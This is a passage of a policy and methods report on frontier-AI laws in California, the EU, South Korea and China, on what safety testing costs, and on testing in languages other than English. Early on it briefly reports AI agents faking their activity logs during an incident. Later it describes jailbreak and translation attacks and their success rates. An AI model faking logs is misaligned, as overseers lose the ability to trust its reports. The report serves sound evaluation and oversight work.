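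They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger than it was at the hearing, though it is still debatable whether the condition about catastrophic risk is met.

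Even a compulsory report would have contained little, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The voluntary investigation produced far more information, but OpenAI limited its scope. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Arnold and Llerena therefore want states to collect reports before anyone is hurt and to have the power to investigate afterwards. This seems right, because the state needs the missing details to judge how serious an incident was.

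OpenAI now also wants stricter rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposes that developers promptly notify any organisation whose security their models get past during development or testing. He lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed it.

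There is little other evidence on compliance. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the break-in. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Vague wording protects a company when the law enforces a document that the company wrote. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

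### The EU's lower thresholds

The EU's AI Act covers much smaller models than California's law does. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. That threshold is a thousandth of California's, and that much training would cost about $140,000 on the assumptions above.

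The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give useful information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU also needs a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, but still need the copyright policy and the summary. None of the duties involves testing for dangerous abilities.

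The Act makes testing compulsory for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model above 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must notify the Commission, test the models (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, secure the weights and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on its abilities or reach.

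Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. It also uses independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. It reports a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The laws of the three American states have no separate reporting category for such breaches.

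The Act calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. In the safety chapter, this mostly means that smaller signatories can ask the AI Office for support or resources, but they must address the same risks as larger ones. This is sensible for a small company with a very capable model, because the company's size does not limit the harm the model can do. However, the AI Office can provide only as much help as its staffing allows.

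OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code when it opened for signature in summer 2025, as did small companies such as the French developer Pleias. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €8 million in annual sales is therefore nearly twice those sales, although any fine has to be proportionate.

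Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk. If the original does not pose systemic risk, the company's duties as provider cover only its changes.

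### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold California also uses, and that meet other criteria on how advanced and risky they are. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout such a system's life, monitor for incidents and send the results to the science ministry. When the law took effect, the ministry said it knew of no system that qualified.

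Korean developers are therefore more likely to face the duties that depend on how people use a system. A company offering generative AI must tell users beforehand that it uses AI and label the output. High-impact uses, such as hiring and lending, also require risk management and human oversight. Small companies have these duties too, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

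In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative service that could influence public opinion. Research and internal company tools are exempt. A technical standard from 2024, most of which carried over into a national standard in November 2025, sets out the tests in detail:

- The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It tests a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
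- It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

Without the third test, a developer could pass the second with a model that refuses everything. Together, the numbers give a small company a clear idea of how much testing is enough, which the American, European and Korean rules do not. But the risks covered are mainly about content, from challenges to state power to discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass without anyone measuring whether it can hack or help with a biological weapon. A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for such harms, since it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000.

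The regulator had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024, so many companies can manage the procedure, but the list does not show how many others failed or gave up. A company that only connects its product to a model someone else has filed can usually complete a simpler registration with the local authorities instead.

### Two invented companies

Suppose a 40-person company in Lisbon fine-tunes an open model for customer service and sells the resulting chatbot in the EU. The company would become the model's provider if its fine-tuning used a third as much compute as the model's original training. The original developer trained the model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third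 of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The company fine-tunes on a billion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold.

The second company, in Seoul, has $60 million in annual revenue and trains its own 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, training takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The company sells access to the model in South Korea and the EU but does not release the weights.

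| Rules | Lisbon company | Seoul company |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| EU | Not the model's provider. As the chatbot's provider, it must make clear that users are talking to a machine and mark generated content | Documentation, information for customers who build on the model, a copyright policy, a training-data summary and an EU representative |
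| South Korea | The Korean notice and labelling rules, if it sells there | Notice and labelling, with more duties for high-impact uses. No duties for the most powerful systems |
| China, if it opened a service to the public there | A base model that has been through filing, plus the content tests | Filing and the content tests |

The Lisbon company would have stricter duties if it sold the chatbot for a high-risk purpose such as screening job applicants, but the EU does not yet apply those rules. In California, it would apparently have no duties as a frontier developer even if its base model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used.

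Outside China, no law requires either company to test its model before release on the basis of the model's capabilities. This could be a serious gap for the Lisbon company, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and the EU's one-third rule is based on how much computing power the company used, not the training's effect.

### How to decide who counts as large

Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can check it against records. California's expert working group on frontier AI warned that a poorly chosen threshold could overlook important companies, but thought training compute might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech (2025). SB 53 combines training compute with revenue in an attempt to cover the largest developers and riskiest models while sparing smaller companies,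 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than the Seoul company has already used. That company could then build a model as capable as the ones California regulates now and still have no duties there. Distillation from a stronger model could let it reach that level sooner.

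Under a revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales can train a frontier model without having to publish a framework or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. Any developer that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford to write a framework, so the test mostly exempts well-funded companies with low sales.

Thresholds based on capability would deal with both problems, because a company's duties would depend on what its model can do. Companies' own frameworks already work this way. OpenAI says it keeps its Preparedness Framework independent of legal compute thresholds. Lehane wants Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" rules, but he would apply them to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups and small developers far from the frontier. He does not explain what should happen when a start-up without much money reaches the frontier.

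The main objection is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. A small company would have to pay for tests to prove it is exempt, and would learn the answer only after paying to train the model. A careless company could escape regulation by doing a poor job of drawing out its model's abilities in tests, since a model that scores badly would fall below the threshold. Established developers might also welcome a rule that made every new competitor buy expensive tests. California's Department of Technology has to consider some of these questions when it reviews SB 53's definitions, including whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

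When Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, he objected, according to Xinhua, that it set strict standards based on model size without properly considering whether anyone would use the system in a high-risk setting. Capability thresholds alone would not fix this, since a weak model can do harm if a hospital relies on it too much. Rules on particular uses, such as South Korea's, address that risk better.

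A combination of measures would probably work best. Companies above a computing power threshold could be required to run a short, standard set of tests, and the results could determine whether they have further duties. Regulators would also need a power like the European Commission's to designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Reporting incidents takes little work until something goes wrong, so there is a good case for requiring it of developers of any size. SB 53 only encourages this for models below its threshold.

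*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in carrying out the law. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to pass any change to the definitions.

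## What testing costs and how to make it cheaper

Whether a small company could afford to prove that a law does not cover it depends mainly on the kind of test. Asking a model a fixed set of questions can cost less than $100 in computing, while having it reproduce published research costs nearly $10,000. A trial with human participants can cost several times that in wages alone. Most known ways to save money work best on tests that are already cheap.

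### Prices by kind of test

The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the non-profit EleutherAI, collected the costs of running benchmarks in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

| Kind of test | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | HELM, a broad set of language tests, at 2022 prices | $85 to $10,926 per model |
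| Agent tasks | TAU-bench Airline, simulated customer service | $0.31 to $180 per agent |
| Agent tasks | SWE-bench Verified Mini, 50 software faults to repair | $4 to $1,600 per agent |
| Agent tasks | GAIA, 165 tasks for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 per agent |
| Research replication | PaperBench, 20 machine-learning papers to reproduce | About $9,500 per agent |
| Comparison of many models | Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 in total |

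An agent test costs more per question because the model may take dozens of steps on each task, and the tester pays for every step. The leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost $40,000, or about $1.84 each. In PaperBench, the model's own work costs about $400 per paper, and an automated grader adds $66. A stronger grader would cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as the model's work.

The cost of testing varies greatly with the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June prices for GAIA of $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with a Claude model, using the same scaffold. The scaffold also affects the cost, and spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. But a company testing for dangerous abilities cannot choose a combination on price alone, because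 good elicitation may require a more expensive one.

These prices are mostly for a single run. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. On a customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight.

Nearly all the benchmarks in the table measure ability. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests is usually a fixed set of questions, so it is among the cheaper tests. A test of how a model behaves when it has tools costs about as much as any other agent test.

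### Experts, volunteers and software flaws

For the most serious risks, computing may be a small part of the cost of testing. Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2 allowed for up to 512 hours of participants' work (2 × 16 people × 16 hours). At an assumed $100 an hour for people with suitable training, that work would cost about $51,000, excluding the cost of grading the reports. At the same rate and 40 hours a week, METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed would have cost about $110,000 in staff time.

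Difficult hacking tests may require unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it could mean letting a model probe software that other people are using.

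A cheaper substitute is to use recently disclosed flaws, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, but testers have to replace these with newer ones for each generation of models. Tests that involve hazardous or classified information may also need secure facilities and vetted staff. A small company would probably do better to pay for time at an organisation that already has both than to set up its own.

### A small budget

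Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 500 prompts in each of three languages and asks each prompt five times. That produces 7,500 answers. At 1,500 tokens per answer, the model processes 11.25 million tokens, which cost about $56 at an assumed $5 per million.

The company also wants a person to check one answer in ten. Checking 750 answers at three minutes each takes 37.5 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $1,500, about 27 times as much as the computing. Even if the model reasons at length and uses ten times as many tokens, the computing costs only about $560.

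With agent tasks, running the model costs more than labour. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84, 7,500 runs would cost about $13,800. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models' performance and prices, reported in June that an average task in its general index cost $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 with Claude Fable 5. At those prices, 7,500 tasks would cost between $300 and about $24,400. So a company testing a chatbot should mainly look for ways to save labour, and one testing an agent should look for ways to run fewer or shorter tasks.

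### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts depends on the difference the company wants to detect. To compare two models with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it needs roughly this many independent prompts per model:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to the conventional choices of 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists) and 5% significance (a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none). With failure rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430 prompts per model, so the company's 500 are enough in each language. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 7% one takes about 2,200 prompts per model.

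The number of prompts needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 prompts per model. A test using AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests, has only about a 23% chance of detecting that difference. If a developer announces that it has halved a 1% failure rate based on a test this size, the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

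Comparing one model with a fixed limit takes fewer prompts, because only one of the two rates is uncertain. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an example in which about 185 prompts are enough to distinguish a 10% rate from a fixed 5% limit. This comparison is also more useful for many release decisions.

Repeating a prompt adds less information than using a new one, since a model that refuses once will probably refuse again. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With five answers per prompt, the company's 2,500 answers in one language are equivalent to about 830 independent answers if the correlation is 0.5, and about 540 if it is 0.9.

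Repeats are still useful for finding prompts that a model handles inconsistently. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each. The tests varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts across repeats. For one model, a single answer matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at the lowest temperature, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones. The company should therefore test at the temperature its customers will get, and it can run fewer repeats if that temperature is low.

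A more discriminating test can also replace many prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign failing would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers in a test meant to tell a 0.1% failure rate from 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are invented, and a real team would need to measure its success rate on a model known to be unsafe. Developers rarely publish that rate, so it is hard to know how much evidence of safety a failed attack on their model provides.

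### Smaller tests keep the ranking but lose the failure rate

Fixed question sets contain a lot of repetition. The EvalEval article reports that researchers cut the computing needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. Another group replaced the 14,000 questions in MMLU with 100 selected ones, with an error of about 2%.

Testers can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to separate good agents from bad ones. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The correlation between the short and full rankings averaged 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The method typically saved $70 per agent on GAIA and $189 on a web-browsing benchmark, but someone must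 first run five to ten agents on all the tasks.

The short tests were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score, especially when the scaffold changed. Ndzomga advises against using the method when people need an absolute measure of ability. Developers usually need one to decide whether to release a model. If one model fails on 2% of harmful requests and another on 4%, a short test may correctly rank the first as safer, but a company with a limit of 1% should release neither.

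Choosing prompts by past results is particularly risky in a safety test. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that, of 6,000 prompts given to seven models, only 509 drew a harmful answer from any model and only 18 from all seven. Ndzomga's rule would keep only the prompts on which three or four of the seven models failed, and discard the rest, including the 5,491 that drew no harmful answers. A new model may fail on some of those, and the company would not find out.

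A random sample avoids this bias, and the company can calculate its margin of error. If a model fails on 25 of 500 prompts, the true rate is probably between about 3.4% and 7.3%. If it fails on 5 of 100, the range is about 2% to 11%. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), random subsets generally preserved the full score better than subsets chosen to avoid similar prompts, but they were still off by an average of 9.7 percentage points when the most prompts were removed. For the chatbot company, cutting four-fifths of the prompts would save only $45 in computing, which isn't worth more than doubling the margin of error.

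Developers can also save money on agent tests by ending some runs early. Shi and colleagues trained a program on records of earlier agents to predict whether a run would succeed and to stop it once the outcome seemed clear. Across three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of the steps and changed each agent's success rate by one or two percentage points on average. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a fault at step 23 but carried on until step 45, so the run could have been stopped about halfway. In a test of conduct, however, those last 22 steps are worth running, because an agent that has finished its job can still delete a file or go somewhere it shouldn't.

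### Screening before the expensive test

A company that tests every version of a model during development can run a cheap test each time and save the full test for versions that look worrying. Suppose the cheap test costs $56 and the full test costs $9,500. If two of ten versions go on to the full test, the total is $19,560, compared with $95,000 for running the full test on all ten.

Existing scores can sometimes serve as the screen. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly tests of ability. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, they could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points, or 4.6 points using a cheaper set of five. They have published the code and data. The predictions are accurate enough to show that a small model is probably far below the frontier in coding, and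 so a poor candidate for an expensive hacking test. They are not accurate enough to estimate a failure rate, because an error of four points could make a 5% rate look like 1%.

If a version passes the screen by mistake, nobody tests it further. To reduce this risk, the company can try the screen on a model known to have the dangerous ability and set a cautious pass mark. It should also run the full test on the version it intends to release, whatever the screen shows. In the example above, this full test adds at most $9,500.

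### Automated graders and the people who check them

An automated grader can grade all 7,500 answers for roughly the price of generating them, but different graders give different failure rates. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight graders to the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models under attack. A person had judged 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's to be harmful. The graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two graders disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, and one of those two was flagging refusals that mentioned bombs as harmful.

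A person can also use the disagreements to decide which answers are most worth reading. All eight graders agreed on 928 answers, passing 918 and flagging 10. A person who read only those 10 and the 112 disputed answers would have found at least 45 of the 48 harmful ones in about six hours, instead of the 52 needed to read everything. Wan and colleagues relied on one person's labels and one set of English prompts, so another company's graders might miss more.

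Graders that do well on ordinary prompts may do badly on jailbreaks, which can produce garbled answers unlike those the graders learned from. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a grader agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers but tended to miss harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, on 6,442 human-checked answers to adversarial prompts, graders did only slightly better than chance on average and usually overstated the attackers' success. A company therefore needs to check its graders against human judgments separately for each kind of test.

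With the results of that check, it can correct the grader's total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction of this kind, which in its simplest form is:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grader flags 6% of answers, and the human check shows that it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The corrected failure rate is (6% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or about 4.5%. But if the 2% comes from two false alarms in 100 harmless answers, the real false-alarm rate could be from about 0.6% to 7%, and the corrected failure rate from about 6% down to zero. With 14 false alarms in 700 harmless answers, the corrected rate is between about 3.1% and 5.4%, assuming the 90% detection rate is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that small human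 samples make such corrections unstable.

The chatbot company can learn more from its 37.5 hours, enough to read 750 answers, if a person reads every answer the grader flags and a random sample of the rest. If the grader flags 6% of 7,500 answers, reading all 450 removes the false alarms and leaves time for 300 unflagged answers, each from a different prompt. If none of those 300 is harmful, the rule of three puts the share of harmful answers among the unflagged ones at no more than about 1%.

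### Free results and free software

Some tests are unnecessary because someone else has already run them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has free safety results for 78 model releases. Its chemical-weapons test puts the chance of a successful jailbreak in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. A company choosing which model to build on can use these results to compare candidates without paying for any tests, but the results do not cover its own instructions, tools or fine-tuning.

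Results for individual prompts are more useful after fine-tuning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page has the responses of 81 models to 400 harmful requests. A company whose base model is among them could put the same requests to its fine-tuned version for about $3, at the prices assumed above, and see which refusals have disappeared. A fair comparison requires the same settings and grader. The lab marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models, but that matters little here because a new failure is easy to spot if the base model refused nearly everything.

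Most published results are only a single score, so developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for the same run again. EvalEval's project Every Eval Ever offers a common format for full results, with tools that convert records from popular testing software such as Inspect. Inspect, which is free from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs the prompts, applies a grader and records the results, so a small company does not need to write that software itself. The company still has to supply the prompts and the people who check the answers.

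## Testing for regional languages and local conditions

Most public safety tests are in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications, more than 90% of which covered only English. A company that sells a chatbot in Nairobi or Jakarta therefore can't tell much from published scores about how the model will respond to its customers.

Models learn languages from their training text, and most languages have far less of it than English. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, models follow instructions less reliably and are less safe in languages with less text. Developers also teach refusals mainly with English examples, so a model can write fluent Spanish and still refuse less often in it than in English. The filters around the model and the automated graders that score it can also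 misread a language. Some harms also depend on a country's laws, politics, religion or public services. For example, a kindly worded answer doesn't help a suicidal user in Seoul if it gives the number of an American crisis line.

### Safe in English, less safe elsewhere

Choi and colleagues assembled 450 attack prompts for each of ten countries, in one main language per country. The prompts covered local crimes, social conflicts and politics. The researchers used other AI models to disguise the requests and kept versions that had already worked against a model. The table covers five of the ten leading models they tested and gives the share of attacks that drew an unsafe answer from each, including partial or indirect help.

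| Model | US (English) | Spain (Spanish) | South Korea (Korean) | UAE (Arabic) | Average of ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 48.2% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 45.8% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.2% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% |

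Testing Grok 4.20 only on the American prompts would have made it look very safe. Its worst result was in Spanish, which has plenty of training text, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main cause. Safety training that concentrated on English would explain the pattern better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well everywhere, but it failed on about 41 attacks in the UAE, compared with 2 in the United States. Mistral Large 3 failed nearly every time, so its results barely differed between countries.

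The prompts differed between countries, so some of these gaps may come from harder prompts rather than from the language. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) avoided this problem by giving the same 500 prompts to ten models in 12 South Asian languages. The share of unsafe answers was 1.0% for Grok-3, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20.7% for GPT-4o mini and 49.5% for a small Qwen model. Safe answers were more common in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia and Punjabi. Some models also refused far too many harmless prompts. A small Mistral model refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi.

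Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a model's answers to a prompt got the same verdict in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is a very strict test, because even if each answer had an independent 84% chance of getting the model's usual verdict, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The AI grader's mistakes also add to the apparent inconsistency, since its agreement with human reviewers was good but far from perfect.

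The gap in safeguards between English and other languages has narrowed for the simplest attacks. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* that simple translation into four African languages now mostly fails, though they tested only 47 prompts.

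### Filters and graders that misread a language

A company that cannot retrain its model may rely on a filter to make up for weak refusals. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five filters in 11 languages on hateful statements that contained no slurs or swearing, and on harmless statements that looked like hate, for instance because the writer quoted an insult to object to it. Here are the results for two of the filters.

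| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both filters missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language, but a company that measured only false alarms would conclude that both served Hindi speakers best.

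A larger filter may not help in some languages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of hateful from harmless statements, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen filter averaged 0.81 in nine of the languages, up from 0.65 for a much smaller version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the task was possible in both languages. The comparison is a little unfair because developers built these filters to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the researchers also work for Tuteliq, a company that builds its own safety systems.

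The accuracy of automated graders also varies by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 6.7% of Korean answers. The grader's most common error was to pass an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. Human reviewers judged an average of 14.9% of answers unacceptable for the better of the two models tested, and a grader that is wrong about 19% of the time cannot measure a failure rate of that size without correction. Developers should check their graders against people separately in each language, because a correction worked out in English may be badly wrong in Japanese.

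### A request that loses its risk in translation

Many South Korean tenants rent under a system called *jeonse*. They give the landlord a large lump sum in place of monthly rent and get it back when the lease ends.

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot, in Korean, to write an advertisement for a *jeonse* flat without mentioning its mortgage. The flat is worth 300 million won, the landlord owes the bank 200 million, and the tenant's deposit will be 220 million. If the landlord goes bankrupt and the flat sells for its full value, the bank takes its 200 million first. The tenant gets back 100 million and loses 120 million won, or roughly $80,000.

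Translated into English, this becomes a request for a rental advertisement that mentions a deposit but not the owner's mortgage. An English-speaking reader would probably imagine a deposit of one or two months' rent, and landlords seldom advertise their mortgages, so a grader working from the translation would pass a helpful answer. A Korean reviewer would recognise the danger and expect the model to tell the landlord to disclose the loan.

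Choi and colleagues included a more blatant version, in which the user wants to forge the property register. They point out that translating general English prompts into Korean could not produce a scam like this.

A test set has to specify a country as well as a language, because a prompt that is a useful test in one country can stop being one in another. In Vij and colleagues' study, Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The translators had written the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but the reviewers judged the answers by Canadian law.

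### How to build a local test set

Testers start by deciding which harms matter locally. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), asked specialists from nine Asian countries to name their main concerns about bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the Indian group chose gender, religion and caste, and the South Korean group chose gender, region and physical appearance. A standard Western bias test might well leave out caste and region.

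Native speakers then write the prompts, or at least rewrite translated ones, because literal translation can weaken a test. The translators in Vij and colleagues' study were told to leave people's names unchanged, but the researchers later warned that English names in a non-English prompt produce an odd mixture of languages, and recommended adapting names, places and cultural references.

Some test prompts should mention the local problem only in passing, as a real user would. When Choi and colleagues put a cultural taboo at the centre of a short question, the leading models detected it 83.2% of the time. The rate fell to 49.9% when the taboo was a detail in a longer task, such as a plan that included chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death. Testing with direct questions alone would have made the models seem much more culturally sensitive than users would find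 them.

Next, a second speaker checks the translations. In *IndicSafe*, reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translated prompts and replaced 28, or 3.9%. If the unchecked prompts were faulty at the same rate, about 200 faulty ones remained. That may not affect an average much, but a developer should reread any prompt that produces a surprising result before attributing the result to the model.

At least two people then label each item without seeing each other's labels. Choi and colleagues chose their prompts this way, using two native speakers per country who had each lived there for at least 15 years, and discarded any prompt that either speaker thought invalid. The pairs agreed 92.7% to 98.1% of the time on each yes-or-no question, but only moderately on ratings from 1 to 5. The same method works for labelling a model's answers.

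Simple agreement can flatter the labellers, because two people who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people each call 10% of answers harmful and agree on 92% of all answers. By chance, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

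Low agreement among reviewers may mean that the instructions are unclear or that the reviewers hold different views. In the joint study, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their own verdicts on a second reading. They recommended replacing "acceptable" and "unacceptable" with a scale of several levels. Publishing how the labels split would also help readers see which failures are clear and which are debatable.

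The test set has to be large enough to compare languages fairly. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a model has a true error rate of 10% in all of ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each will still show a gap of 9.2 percentage points, on average, between the best and worst results, so a language may rank last only by chance. To detect one language whose true error rate is 10 points higher, a tester needs about 200 cases per language, and to detect a 5-point difference, about 800. Comparing both missed harm and false alarms requires that many harmful cases and that many harmless ones in each language.

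### Joint tests and shared prompts

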